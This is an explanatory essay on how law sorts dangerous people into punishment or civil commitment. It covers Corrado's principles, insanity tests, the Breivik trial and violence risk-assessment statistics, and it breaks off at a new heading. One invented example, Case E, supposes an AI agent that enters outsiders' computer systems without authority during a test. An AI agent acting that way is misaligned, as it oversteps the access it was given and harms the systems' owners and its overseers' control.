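# Dangerous agents and the law: punishment for the responsible, commitment for the non-responsible

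## Punishment, commitment and the people neither covers

Many legal systems sort dangerous people into two groups, according to whether they are responsible for their conduct. The state may punish responsible people for crimes they have committed, but it may not lock them up merely because they are likely to commit more. If people are not responsible, usually because of a serious mental disorder, the state may confine them to keep others safe but may not punish them. This division is often called the two-track system, though German lawyers use that phrase for a criminal code that contains both punishments and preventive measures.

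Michael Corrado, an American law professor, states this division as two principles in his book *Presumed Dangerous*. *The Preventive State*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, reproduces them. Under the first, the punishment principle, the state may use force to control crime by people who are generally responsible for what they do only by punishing them or threatening to, "regardless of how dangerous they may be". Under the second, the detention principle, the state may use only preventive detention and treatment against people who are dangerous because they lack general responsibility. Corrado holds that these principles were central to American criminal justice until recently.

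The important word in each principle is "only". The punishment principle forbids the state to detain a responsible person as a precaution, and the detention principle forbids it to punish someone nobody could fairly blame.

A responsible person, in this sense, can understand what he does and guide his conduct by reasons, so others may fairly blame him when he does wrong. Causing harm or having to pay for it does not make someone responsible in this sense. A company, for example, can owe damages for an accident that was nobody's fault. Corrado's word "generally" matters when a responsible person is not to blame for a particular act. A healthy driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure is not to blame for the crash, but he is still a generally responsible person, and the state should not commit him to a hospital as though he were not. Stephen Morse and Richard Bonnie argue in *Abolition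 of the Insanity Defense Violates Due Process* that it is fundamentally unfair for the state to blame and punish an offender who was not responsible for his crime. The insanity defence applies this principle through tests that differ from place to place.

Desert is what a person merits for a past wrong. In this area of law it mainly limits punishment, though people often hear the word as a call for harshness. Law & Liberty points out that retributivists, who justify punishment by desert, insist that it must not exceed what the offender deserves, and that many theorists who reject retributivism still accept that the state should punish only the guilty. Because desert depends on past wrongs, a robber may deserve five years for a robbery last spring but deserves nothing yet for one he may commit next spring.

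Preventive detention is confinement justified by the harm a person may do in future. Civil commitment, which is compulsory confinement on grounds of mental disorder and danger without any finding of blame, is one form of it. Corrado says bluntly in *Responsibility and Control* (2005) that commitment is nothing other than preventive detention, though hospitals and doctors make it look gentler, and the practical consequences support him. A sentence should be in proportion to the crime, whereas detention lasts as long as the danger does. In the United States, the courts also class properly run preventive detention as regulation rather than punishment, so the constitutional protections for punishment, such as the presumption of innocence and the ban on trying someone twice for the same offence, do not directly apply. The detained person keeps the right to know why the state is holding him. A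 great deal therefore depends on whether a person is classed as responsible or non-responsible, and a mistake either way can harm him.

### Corrado's four boxes

Corrado finds two presuppositions behind the rule. The first is that the state may punish only people who are responsible for what they do. The second is that people are responsible only if they had a fair idea of what their conduct would lead to and a real chance to act differently, which includes control over their own behaviour. A person may have or lack each of these two capacities, awareness and control, so the possible combinations form a table with four boxes.

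| | Understands well enough what his acts will lead to | Does not understand well enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Has enough control over his conduct** | 1. The state may punish | 2. The state may detain but not punish |
| **Has too little control** | 3. The state may detain but not punish | 4. The state may detain but not punish |

Only people in box 1 can be punished, because only they have both capacities. Someone who acts calmly and deliberately under a delusion about what his act will do belongs in box 2. Someone who knows what he is doing and that it is wrong but cannot stop himself belongs in box 3. A person in a violent delirium, who neither understands nor controls what he does, belongs in box 4.

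The table has no row or column for danger, but "may detain" applies only if the person is also dangerous. American law has required both mental illness and danger to commit anyone, so the state has no ground to hold a harmless man with severe delusions, even though he falls in box 2 or box 4. Danger also doesn't move anyone out of box 1. The state may punish an entirely sane and extremely dangerous man if he has committed a crime, but it may not detain him just for being dangerous.

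The scheme is least stable at box 3. Stephen Morse, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks it makes no sense to say that a rational person lacks control over what he intentionally does. On his view, the bottom row of the table disappears and the people in box 3 belong in box 1. Corrado thinks the idea of lost control is coherent. Some American states have passed laws on sexual offenders that treat people in box 3 as both punishable and detainable, which the original table forbids. Corrado worries that if those offenders are responsible and the state may detain them anyway, it is hard to say why it should not detain the people in box 1 as well.

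### Desert, disease and the gap

In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy* (2011), Morse calls the existing law of preventive detention "desert/disease jurisprudence". Under this law, the state may take away a dangerous person's liberty for long only if he deserves it for a crime or has a mental disease that makes him dangerous. Morse defends both limits and accepts that keeping to them will make the public somewhat less safe.

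"Disease" is a convenient but slightly loose label, best read as short for a disorder that takes responsibility away. On Corrado's account, a disorder matters because of its effect on awareness or control, and many people with a psychiatric diagnosis have both. A man with severe depression who steals a car, for example, may be as blameworthy as any other car thief.

The punishment principle allows no force against a responsible person except punishment and the threat of it. Punishment requires a crime and may not exceed what the crime deserves. So if a dangerous, responsible person has committed no crime, or has served his sentence for every crime he committed, the state must leave him at liberty, however good its evidence that he will do harm. People in this position fall into the gap between punishment and commitment. Kimberly Kessler Ferzan's *Beyond Crime and Commitment* describes the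 gap in much the same way: the criminal law punishes responsible actors, the civil law confines the mentally ill, and the state cannot substantially restrict the liberty of responsible people until they have committed a crime.

The state still has the threat of punishment, but this works only on people who mind being punished. Christopher Slobogin, another American legal scholar, uses the suicide bomber as his model of someone who does not. According to Corrado, Slobogin argues that neither death, prison nor reprisals against the bomber's community will deter him.

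The gap follows from the two principles, so careful drafting alone cannot close it. A legislature that wants to close it has to give up part of one principle or reclassify the people in the gap. Legislatures have mostly reclassified. Ferzan describes criminal codes that now cover early preparation for a crime, conduct that deserves little or no punishment, because the real aim is to imprison dangerous people. On the medical side, she thinks the Supreme Court has failed to find a test of mental disease that separates sexual predators from ordinary criminals in a principled way. Morse argues similarly in *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders* that the law has tried to fill the gap both openly and covertly, and that many of the devices it uses confuse moral categories with medical ones.

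People already committed to a hospital can also end up covered by neither punishment nor commitment. Terry Foucha was charged in Louisiana with aggravated burglary and illegally firing a gun. Drugs had so affected his mind that he did not know what he was doing, and the court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a mental hospital. In 1988 the hospital recommended his release. Two court-appointed doctors agreed that he was no longer insane, but they would not certify that he was no longer dangerous, partly because he might take drugs again. Louisiana law required him to prove that he was safe, and the court kept him in the hospital. He had not been convicted and had no illness to treat, so the only remaining reason to hold him was that he might be dangerous. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that this was not enough to keep him confined.

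Corrado (1996), in *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey*, doubts that this apparently firm endorsement of the rule protects very much. Justice O'Connor, who agreed with the result, indicated in a separate opinion that states could abolish the insanity defence. A state that did so could convict a man in Foucha's position and imprison him, sane or not, until his sentence ended.

### Confinement the rule does not explain

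The rule has had exceptions from the start. Quarantine is the oldest and least controversial, since the state may confine a person with a dangerous infection even if she is fully rational. In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, Thomas Douglas finds that quarantine has much in common with preventive detention. The person confined doesn't deserve it in either case, and both measures, unlike civil commitment, usually fall on people who are more or less fully autonomous. According to *The Big Minority View* (2025), most American states have enforceable quarantine statutes that can apply to an individual. The paper also describes an ethical limit on such measures, which is that they should restrain people no more than the danger requires. One could defend the rule by limiting it to crime, and Corrado's wording does say "crime". A robber's dangerousness, unlike an infected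 person's, depends on what he will decide to do.

That reply doesn't apply to pre-trial detention, which is about crime. The federal Bail Reform Act allowed courts to refuse bail to people awaiting trial because they were judged dangerous, even when nobody feared they would flee or intimidate witnesses. The defendants in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) objected that this punished people who were legally innocent. The Supreme Court answered that Congress had intended the detention as regulation, not punishment, and that protecting the community from danger was a legitimate regulatory purpose.

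Corrado has some sympathy for the objection that a court cannot make it acceptable to lock up innocent people by calling it something else. But he also finds the Court's answer hard to dismiss, because taxation, military service and quarantine all restrict freedom, and nobody thinks the state may impose them only on criminals. His main difficulty with *Salerno* is that its reasoning has no obvious limit. The statute covered only people under indictment for serious crimes, and only until trial. But the Court weighed the community's safety against the individual's liberty, and nothing in that argument restricts it to people awaiting trial for serious crimes.

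Klein and Wittes (2011) think the exceptions are too extensive for the rule to describe American law accurately. They call the belief that the United States prohibits preventive detention a civic myth, and say that the federal government and all fifty states have a wide range of statutes that permit it and often use them. Wartime detention is first in the list Wittes published on Lawfare.

They are probably right about the myth, if the myth is that preventive detention is rare. But Corrado's rule permits preventive detention of people who are not responsible, so detention statutes count against it only if they reach responsible people. Enough of them do, including those for wartime and pre-trial detention, that American law can't be said to simply follow the rule. Law & Liberty reports that Corrado himself concludes in *Presumed Dangerous* that the punishment principle survives "though barely"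 and that the detention principle has shrunk considerably. It is safer to treat the two principles as a standard for judging what legal systems do, though whether it is a good standard is a separate question.

### Five cases

The following cases are invented. Some fit the rule comfortably and some do not.

**Case A.** A man with untreated psychosis attacks his neighbour. He has a delusion that the neighbour has been pumping gas through the wall to kill him.

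**Case B.** A sane man with several convictions for robbery is about to finish his latest sentence. He calmly tells the prison staff that he will rob again when he gets out.

**Case C.** A man with a severe mental disorder kills someone. He knows what he is doing and has some power to stop himself, but the disorder leaves him with much less than most people have.

**Case D.** A dog has bitten two people. It has an owner, who did not want it to bite anyone.

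**Case E.** During a test, an AI agent (a program that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal) enters outsiders' computer systems without authority from anyone.

Case A seems to belong in box 2, or in box 4 if the psychosis also destroyed the man's control. Case B is in box 1, but once his sentence ends, neither punishment nor commitment covers him. Case C is hard to place because Corrado's table allows only for enough control or too little, and this man is near the line. The dog is plainly not responsible, but the table was not designed for dogs, and the law can also deal with the dog's owner. It is not obvious which box, if any, the AI agent belongs in.

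Anyone handling one of these cases has to make four decisions in order. The first is whether the person is responsible, because that determines whether danger can count as a reason for confinement. Danger is half of the argument for confinement in case A, but under Corrado's rule it doesn't count at all in case B, and an official who began with the danger might be tempted to find the robber disordered just to keep him. The second decision is about danger itself, including how likely the harm is, how serious, and how soon. The third is the choice of response, from release through treatment or supervision to confinement, which has to be one that the first two answers permit. The last is review. A fixed sentence has an end date, but confinement for danger has none, so somebody must keep checking whether the person is still disordered and still dangerous. Foucha's doctors found him sane in 1988,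 but the ruling that this entitled him to leave came four years later.

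## Deciding whether an agent was responsible

Courts presume that an adult defendant was responsible for what he did. They examine the question only when somebody, usually the defence, claims that a mental disorder affected him at the time. The court must then judge his state of mind during that one past act. For children, most legal systems avoid this inquiry by setting a minimum age of responsibility, which is 15 in Norway (Linda Gröning, 2021).

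### The tests

In 1843 an English jury acquitted Daniel M'Naghten, who had shot the prime minister's secretary under the delusion that the Tories were persecuting him. The acquittal caused an outcry, and judges then laid down a rule for such cases that many American states still use. According to the summary by the Wisconsin State Public Defender in *SCOTUS* (2020), a defendant is not responsible if he did not know the nature and quality of his act, or did not know that it was wrong.

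Later tests changed the wording, and some added a second way to be excused. Corrado quotes the federal statute and the Model Penal Code, which American lawyers drafted for the states to copy.

| Test | Failure of understanding that excuses | Does loss of control also excuse? |
|---|---|---|
| M'Naghten rule (England, 1843) | He did not know what he was doing, or did not know that it was wrong | No |
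| Model Penal Code, section 4.01 (1962) | He lacked substantial capacity to appreciate that his act was criminal or wrongful | Yes, if he lacked substantial capacity to conform his conduct to the law |
| US federal statute (1984) | He was unable to appreciate the nature and quality of his act, or its wrongfulness | No |
| German Criminal Code, section 20 | He was unable to appreciate that his act was unlawful | Yes, if he was unable to act on that appreciation |

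All four require that the incapacity come from a mental disorder or, in Germany, from one of a few listed conditions that also include a profound disturbance of consciousness. Small differences in wording can decide a case. A man may "know" that killing is wrong in the sense that he would give the right answer if asked, but not appreciate it in any fuller sense. A test of "substantial capacity" can excuse someone who had a little capacity left, whereas the federal statute requires that his disorder was severe and left him unable to appreciate what he did.

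Kansas has a narrower rule than any of these. Since 1995, defendants there have been able to use mental illness to show that they did not intend the crime, but not to show that they did not know it was wrong. James Kahler, who had killed four members of his family, argued that this was unconstitutional. In *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), the US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the Constitution does not require a state to acquit someone whose illness left him unable to tell right from wrong. Justice Breyer, dissenting, compared two killers with mental illness. The first shoots a man he believes is a dog, and has a defence in Kansas because he did not intend to kill a person. The second shoots a man because he believes a dog ordered him to, and has no defence because he meant to kill a person.

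Kansas judges may still take the illness into account after conviction, by shortening the prison term or sending the offender to a mental health facility. *With Decision in Kahler, SCOTUS Upholds Narrowed Insanity Defense* recounts Breyer's reply that a judge's discretion does not replace a right not to be punished, and that the stigma of a guilty verdict remains. Few states have gone as far as Kansas. According to SCOTUSblog, the dissenters counted 45 states, plus the federal government and the District of Columbia, whose law still includes some inquiry into moral responsibility. The Court left open whether a state could abolish the defence completely.

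In Case A, the man who attacked his neighbour, the outcome can depend on which rule the court applies. He knew that he was attacking a person and meant to, so the Kansas rule would probably not help him at trial. Under M'Naghten, the court must consider whether he knew that the attack was wrong, which depends on what he believed. Bortolotti, Broome and Mameli (2013), in *Delusions and Responsibility for Action*, discuss Bill, a young man with schizophrenia who attacked a neighbour after hallucinating that the neighbour was making noise and insulting him. They point out that assaulting a neighbour who really was noisy would still be wrong, so the hallucination doesn't excuse the attack, even though it explains it.

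The man in case A, by contrast, believed that his neighbour was pumping gas through the wall to kill him. If that had been true, he might have been entitled to use force, so he could well have thought that he was lawfully defending himself. A court should still find out why he did not leave or call the police, though the same psychosis may explain this. He also had a defect of rationality under Corrado's definition, which requires that the defendant acted on a mistaken view of the facts, that he would not have wanted to commit the crime without it, and that correcting it takes unusual measures, such as medication or long therapy. On the facts given, he was not responsible for the attack.

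### Whether anyone "could not help it"

Corrado counted the states that excused a defendant for lack of control. In 1980, thirty states tested both understanding and control, and eighteen tested understanding alone. By 2004, only fifteen tested both, and thirty tested understanding alone. The change began around 1981, when John Hinckley tried to kill President Reagan. A jury found Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity in 1982, and Congress removed control from the federal test in 1984.

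Morse rejects the idea of lost control partly because anyone who acts intentionally has willed what he does. A man who follows a victim home is acting intentionally, unlike someone having a spasm. Morse also argues that a strong desire doesn't excuse the man, because everyone has strong desires and we normally hold people responsible for acting on them. Finally, he uses an old thought experiment in which a policeman stands next to an addict. He expects that no addict would take drugs then, and concludes that addicts can control themselves.

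Other opponents of the control test made a more practical objection. The American Psychiatric Association wrote in 1983 that the line between an irresistible impulse and an impulse not resisted is "probably no sharper than that between twilight and dusk". In *United States v. Moore* (1973), a case about a heroin addict, Judge MacKinnon thought it practically impossible to distinguish defendants who could not obey the law from those who refused to.

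Corrado replies that Morse is mostly attacking a claim nobody makes, that the defendant moved like an automaton. A defence lawyer who says that her client couldn't help himself means that obeying the law was extraordinarily hard for him, much harder than for other people. The fact that an addict would stop with a policeman at his elbow proves only that he would stop if punishment were certain. Punishment is rarely certain, so Corrado thinks a court should look at how great a risk of punishment the person would run.

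He then offers a definition. Someone commits a crime because he is substantially unable to control himself if three things are true:

1. He committed the crime.
2. He had no defect of rationality at the time.
3. The desire that led him to do it would have done so, at that time, in any but the most exceptional circumstances.

Suppose a man with a severe opioid addiction steals painkillers from a pharmacy. He knows that it is theft and that he may well go to prison, so his reasoning is sound. If a camera over the counter would have stopped him, he does not meet the definition. He does meet it if he would have gone ahead despite the camera, a guard at the door and the near-certain loss of his job and his children, and only a policeman standing beside him would have stopped him. This description is coherent, but a court sees only one theft in one set of circumstances and has to guess from his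 history what he would have done in others.

The definition also covers too many people. A determined suicide bomber reasons clearly, and his desire to attack would prevail in almost any circumstances, so he meets all three conditions too. Corrado does not think the bomber lacks control. He says the bomber's desires are more or less coherent, while the addict despises her habit and will regret giving in to it. This is a good distinction, but the definition omits it. To include it, the definition needs a fourth condition, that the person acted against his own settled view of how he wanted to live. Corrado presents his definitions as a way to begin the discussion, so this objection does not refute his account.

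Morse and Corrado disagree less than they seem to. Morse would excuse some sexual offenders who have been to prison several times, hate it, and cannot explain why they took no precautions against offending again. He calls them irrational, whereas Corrado says they have a problem of control. Corrado thinks the label matters because, if the law excuses only irrationality, experts will look for a mistake in what the offender perceived or inferred, find none, and report that he was responsible.

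Corrado has the stronger argument on whether the control test makes sense. The practical objection is more serious, but it is weaker than its supporters suppose, because tests of understanding also depend on lines that nobody can measure. Corrado leaves it to the community to judge how resistant to evidence a belief must be to count as a defect, and how exceptional the circumstances must be in the control test. Critics who reject only the control test on this ground would have to show that experts are noticeably worse at judging control than at judging understanding.

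### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder usually marked by shallow emotion, little guilt or remorse, and indifference to harming others. It is a hard case because people with the disorder generally know the rules and the consequences of breaking them, but seem unmoved by the moral reasons behind the rules.

Existing law mostly treats psychopaths as responsible because they know what they are doing and that it is illegal. They also have a reason to obey the law that doesn't depend on conscience, since someone who feels nothing for his victim can still want to stay out of prison. The Model Penal Code excludes from "mental disease or defect" any abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. Otherwise, a long criminal record could itself become an excuse.

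Corrado's definitions also suggest that a person with psychopathy can be responsible, although he does not apply them to psychopathy. He considers a Catholic who kills an abortion doctor to protect unborn children. No evidence would have changed this man's moral belief, but Corrado does not count that as a defect of rationality, because moral beliefs may not be the kind of belief that evidence can correct. If so, a person with psychopathy who gets the facts right has no such defect either. He also need not have a defect of control, since he may give up a crime as soon as it looks too risky.

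The argument for excusing him starts from what makes blame fair. *Remodelling criminal insanity* (Gröning, Haukvik and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual philosophical view that a responsible agent must be able to recognise and respond to normative reasons as well as factual ones. A man who knows that assault is wrong only in the way he knows where parking is forbidden may lack the understanding that blame presupposes. Morse, who otherwise accepts few excuses, has similarly argued that severe psychopaths lack moral rationality and should not be blamed for violating other people's rights.

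But a man who does not respond to moral reasons may still be able to. The critics' objection to the control test, that it is difficult to tell "could not" from "did not", therefore also applies to a test of moral understanding. The case for excusing is persuasive only for someone who has never, in any setting, shown that he grasps why another person's suffering matters, and a court will seldom have evidence of that. Excusing him would not necessarily be lenient, since commitment might last much longer than a sentence. Morse considers extending preventive detention based on disease to psychopaths, but judges attempts to broaden the disease criterion artificial or unworkable.

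The robber in case B is easier to judge. His calm announcement that he will rob again is no evidence that he cannot stop himself. Nothing suggests that he regrets his robberies or commits them against his own settled wishes, and he would presumably wait if a police van were outside the shop. He is responsible under every test in the table, and most courts would still hold him responsible if he were diagnosed with psychopathy. The answer might be different if he robbed to pay for a severe addiction. Most of the judges in *Moore* found the possibility of excusing such robberies a persuasive reason not to accept addiction as an excuse at all.

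### The Breivik trial

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik set off a bomb in Oslo's government district and then shot people at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. He killed 77 people. He admitted the acts, so the trial was largely about whether he was responsible for them.

Norway's rule differed from the four in the table. Under what Gröning and colleagues call the medical model, a defendant who was psychotic at the time of the crime was not responsible, and nobody had to show that the psychosis had led to the crime. *Reconsidering the Relationship Between Criminal Insanity and Delusions* (2025) explains that the content of a defendant's delusions matters in Anglo-American courts because it may explain the crime, while in Norway delusions matter as proof of his condition. Norwegian lawmakers used psychosis as a stand-in for lost capacity partly to reduce uncertainty and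 problems of proof. In this case it had nearly the opposite effect, because the question of responsibility depended entirely on a diagnosis the psychiatrists disagreed about.

Torgeir Husby and Synne Sørheim diagnosed Breivik with paranoid schizophrenia. He had told them that he led a Knights Templar organisation (which the police say does not exist), that he would soon be regent of Norway, and that he could decide who lived and died there. Agnar Aspaas and Terje Tørrissen, who examined him later, noted that he had never had hallucinations and diagnosed a narcissistic personality disorder with pathological lying. Time's *The Breivik Trial* (2012) reported just before the trial ended that both pairs were standing by their diagnoses and using identical evidence.

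The two sides in court had swapped their usual positions. The prosecutors asked for commitment to psychiatric care. They were not convinced that Breivik was insane, but they had doubts about his sanity. According to Koranyi's report for Reuters (2012), prosecutor Svein Holden told the court that it was worse to send a psychotic man to preventive detention than to send a man who was not psychotic to compulsory care. Breivik wanted the court to find him sane. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Norway*, he wanted people to see the attack as a political statement rather than the act of a lunatic. NewsInEnglish.no (2012) reported that many survivors and victims' families also wanted a finding of sanity.

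The five judges found unanimously that Breivik had not been psychotic. The Oslo District Court's *Verdict and Sentence in the Anders Breivik Trial* (2012) attributes the experts' disagreement mainly to different interpretations of similar observations, though Breivik had also toned down his statements over time. The judges thought that Husby and Sørheim had erred by not considering his claims in the context of the far-right subculture he said he belonged to. They also noted that no other health professional who had assessed him, including staff at the prison where he was held before the first report came out, had found psychosis.

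Their point about subculture is sound, because a belief that many people in a movement share is poor evidence of illness, but it doesn't account for all of Breivik's beliefs. Others on the far right shared his hatred of Islam, but Bortolotti and colleagues point out that his beliefs about his own role were much more idiosyncratic. A later article, *Anders Breivik*, proposes classifying his views as an "extreme overvalued belief", a category between delusion and ordinary conviction. Gröning and colleagues, who include Morse, find two faults in the judgment. The court never justified using the diagnostic manual's threshold for psychosis as the legal threshold for responsibility. It also relied on mistaken claims about mental illness, for example that Breivik's ability to plan was hard to reconcile with schizophrenia.

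The court sentenced him to preventive detention for 21 years, with a minimum of ten. Under Norwegian law in 2012, this was a criminal sentence that a court could give responsible offenders when ordinary imprisonment would not protect society well enough. The judges would otherwise have given him the maximum prison term of 21 years, and the state would have had to release him at 53, when they expected him still to be very dangerous. Under preventive detention, a court can extend his confinement by five years at a time if prosecutors request it.

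Any extension would conflict with Corrado's punishment principle, because the state would be holding a responsible man for what he might do. But Breivik is an awkward example for critics of such sentences, because many people would say that he deserves far more than 21 years for 77 murders. An extension might therefore never exceed what he deserves, even if the court based it on danger. A finding of insanity might not have changed his surroundings much. The Christian Science Monitor reported that he would have been treated indefinitely in a one-man ward inside the prison, with a review every three years.

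In 2020 Norway replaced the word "psychotic" in its rule on criminal responsibility with "severely deviant state of mind". A court must now also decide whether that state made the defendant unaccountable, with emphasis on how badly his grasp of reality and his ability to function had failed. Rosenqvist (2021) calls this a discretionary principle rather than a medical or psychological one. The Norwegian Supreme Court gave its first judgments on the new rule in 2023. In the University of Bergen's *Supreme Court Judgments on Criminal Responsibility*, Gröning and Karl Heinrik Melle object that the judges still put weight on a defendant's ability to plan and that diagnoses still seem to count heavily, which were also problems under the old wording.

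### Signs of bad sorting

Experts can disagree without any of them having made a mistake. The psychiatrist Ingrid Melle thinks that Breivik had schizophrenia all along and that his symptoms had become less obvious by the second assessment, so on her reading the first pair of experts saw clearer symptoms than the second. Disagreement is more worrying when experts agree about what a defendant said and did but still put him in different categories. More interviews will not settle that, because the experts disagree about where the category ends. The court has to decide that itself and give its reasons.

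A second warning is that the crime itself may influence whether a court finds the defendant insane. *Remodelling criminal insanity* followed a pilot study by two of its authors, which examined the published Norwegian insanity cases from 2013 to 2018. The study found that courts judged defendants with similar disorders differently, and that the character of the crime and the defendant's ability to plan may have affected the result. This pattern is worth checking, but a pilot study can't show how common it is.

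Britain had a similar case in David Copeland, who killed three people with nail bombs in London in 1999. John Gunn, one of the psychiatrists at his trial, had no doubt that Copeland had severe schizophrenia, but the court rejected the partial defence of diminished responsibility and convicted him of murder. Gunn concluded that courts defer to psychiatrists until the press and the public find a crime inexcusable. He was on the losing side, though, and severe schizophrenia does not by itself prove that a man was not responsible. In Breivik's case, the Oslo prosecutors went against public opinion by asking for commitment when about 70 per cent of Norwegians thought he should be held responsible.

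The clearest warning sign is a test of responsibility that changes with the result an official wants. In the 1980s, American legislatures removed lack of control from the insanity defence, where it led to acquittals. Corrado observes that it soon returned in laws that lengthen confinement. The Supreme Court made it a condition of detaining sexual offenders after their sentences end. In South Carolina, a jury can find a defendant "guilty but mentally ill" if a mental disorder left him without enough capacity to obey the law, and he goes to prison. If courts can recognise lack of control well enough to detain someone for it, they can't refuse to excuse him on the grounds that it is too hard to recognise.

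## Estimating how dangerous an agent is

A finding that a man was not responsible for an attack does not settle whether he will attack again. The man in case A, who believed his neighbour was gassing him, may be harmless once medication removes the delusion. The robber in case B is responsible and has promised to rob again. In both cases an official has to predict what the person will do. Nobody can check a prediction of "danger" unless it specifies which harm, how likely it is, over what period and under what supervision.

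For case A, a usable forecast might be that the man has a 10 per cent chance of seriously assaulting someone within a year if he lives at home, takes his medication and sees a nurse every week. The figure would probably be higher if he stopped the medication, and it could not be lower over five years than over one.

Large and Nielssen (2018), in *Probability and loss*, complain that risk assessment in mental health deals mainly with how probable a harm is and ignores how much people would lose if it happened. A 30 per cent chance of a shove is a very different risk from a 3 per cent chance of a killing, but an assessor could call either one "high".

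### Opinion, formula and checklist

The oldest method is clinical judgement, in which a psychiatrist or psychologist interviews the person, reads his file and forms an opinion. No rule fixes which facts count or how much. In *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*, Henry Steadman describes how he and Joseph Cocozza tested this method by following defendants in New York who were unfit to stand trial for serious crimes, and whom court-appointed psychiatrists had classed as dangerous or not dangerous. Among those who returned to the community, police arrested 13 of the 96 "dangerous" defendants (14 per cent) and 11 of the 70 others (16 per cent) for a violent crime over three years. The psychiatrists did no better than chance. The study is small and fifty years old, but treatment does not obviously explain the result, since both groups started in maximum-security hospitals.

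An actuarial score uses a formula instead of an opinion. The assessor enters facts such as age and previous convictions, and the formula turns them into a probability, based on what people with similar histories later did. OxRec, which estimates how likely someone leaving prison is to commit another violent offence, has 14 items. According to ADR UK's *Rethinking how we assess the risk of violent reoffending*, it takes about ten minutes to complete from routine records.

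In structured professional judgement, the assessor must consider a fixed list of factors but decides for himself whether the risk is low, moderate or high. A common example is the HCR-20, which covers a person's history, his present clinical state and the plans for managing him. These assessments can take a team many hours.

Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, prefer both structured methods to unaided opinion because the methods are more transparent and reliable. They found that actuarial scores did no better than structured judgement. The choice can still matter in a particular case, because an actuarial score leaves out any fact it has no item for. If it has no item for stated intentions, the robber in case B gets the same score whether or not he announces his next robbery. An assessor using structured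 judgement could take the announcement into account.

Assessors can also review a person's violent incidents to find out what triggered them. Connors and Large (2023) note that this helps staff manage the person but doesn't usually produce a long-term estimate of risk.

### Base rates and mistaken detentions

Four terms are needed to judge any of these methods:

- The **base rate** is the share of the whole group who would do the harm if they were free.
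- **Sensitivity** is the share of those people whom the assessment correctly classes as dangerous.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless people whom the assessment correctly classes as harmless.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of people classed as dangerous who really would do the harm.

Someone facing detention has most reason to ask about positive predictive value, because it is the chance that the state is right about people with his classification. It depends heavily on the base rate:

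positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose officials assess 1,000 people by a hypothetical method with 70 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity, and detain everyone it classes as dangerous. If the base rate is 10 per cent, 100 of the people would do harm, and the officials detain 70 of them. The method also wrongly classes 30 per cent of the 900 harmless people as dangerous, so the officials detain 270 of them. Of the 340 people detained, 70 (about 21 per cent) would do harm.

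| Result for 1,000 people | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detentions | 70 | 210 |
| Mistaken detentions | 270 | 210 |
| Mistaken releases | 30 | 90 |
| Correct releases | 630 | 490 |
| Share of detentions that are correct | 21% | 50% |

The method is equally accurate in both columns. It produces more mistaken detentions in the first because harmless people outnumber dangerous ones by nine to one, and even a modest error rate among 900 people produces many errors. At a 10 per cent base rate and with the same sensitivity, the method would need a specificity of about 92 per cent for half the people detained to be dangerous. An expert who tells a court only that a test is "70 per cent accurate" therefore omits what the court most needs to know, which is how many of the people the test identifies as dangerous actually are.

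Officials can reduce mistaken detentions by raising the risk score at which they detain someone. But they will then release more people who go on to do harm, unless they also find a better test.

### How accurate the tools are

Fazel and colleagues combined results for nine widely used tools, from 73 samples in 13 countries. Of the 24,847 people in the samples, 5,879 (24 per cent) offended during an average follow-up of about four years. Assessors using the tools for predicting violence had classed 92 per cent of the people who became violent as a moderate or high risk (the tools' sensitivity), but also 64 per cent of those who did not (a specificity of 36 per cent).

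In the typical sample, 41 per cent of the people in those two risk groups went on to be violent. Fazel and colleagues express this as a "number needed to detain" of two, meaning the state would have to detain about two such people to prevent one from being violent. For sexual offending, the figure was 23 per cent of those at moderate or high risk. The tools were much better at identifying people who were safe to release, since 91 per cent of those classed as low risk for violence committed none.

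These results come from groups in which violence was common, with a median base rate of 32 per cent. In a group where only 10 per cent would be violent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 14 per cent. Specificity was low partly because the researchers counted moderate risk as a prediction of violence. When they grouped moderate risk with low risk instead, specificity rose considerably and sensitivity fell.

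More recent evidence doesn't suggest a great improvement. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. Most of the studies reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a tool gave a randomly chosen person who later became violent a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. The combined AUCs for predicting violence ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the tool. The ten historical items of the HCR-20, used alone, had the highest AUC, but the differences between tools were too small to show which was best.

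Fazel and colleagues point out that established tools for predicting heart disease have AUCs in this range. But someone wrongly classed as at high risk of heart disease may take a pill he doesn't need, while a mistake about violence can lead to years of detention, so a court can reasonably hold its tools to a higher standard than a cardiologist does.

An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool could rank everyone correctly and still estimate each person's risk at twice its true level, so researchers should also check its calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. Only one of the 50 studies reported calibration. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 as having a high risk of bias, though they concede that their rating method, which came from general medicine, may have been too strict for research on crime.

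Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) did check calibration in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*. They compared estimates from OxRec, a tool built from Swedish records, with police records for 1,770 people in England one and two years after release. The Swedish version consistently underestimated the probability of violent reoffending, but after the researchers adjusted it, its estimates matched the English results well. This is good evidence for the adjusted tool, but it also shows that a formula imported from another country can give inaccurate percentages. Dickson, Short and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending*, describe another English test, which also examines whether information such as school exclusion improves the predictions. Fazel is an author of both studies, so a test by an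 unconnected team would also be useful.

### Mistakes that stay hidden

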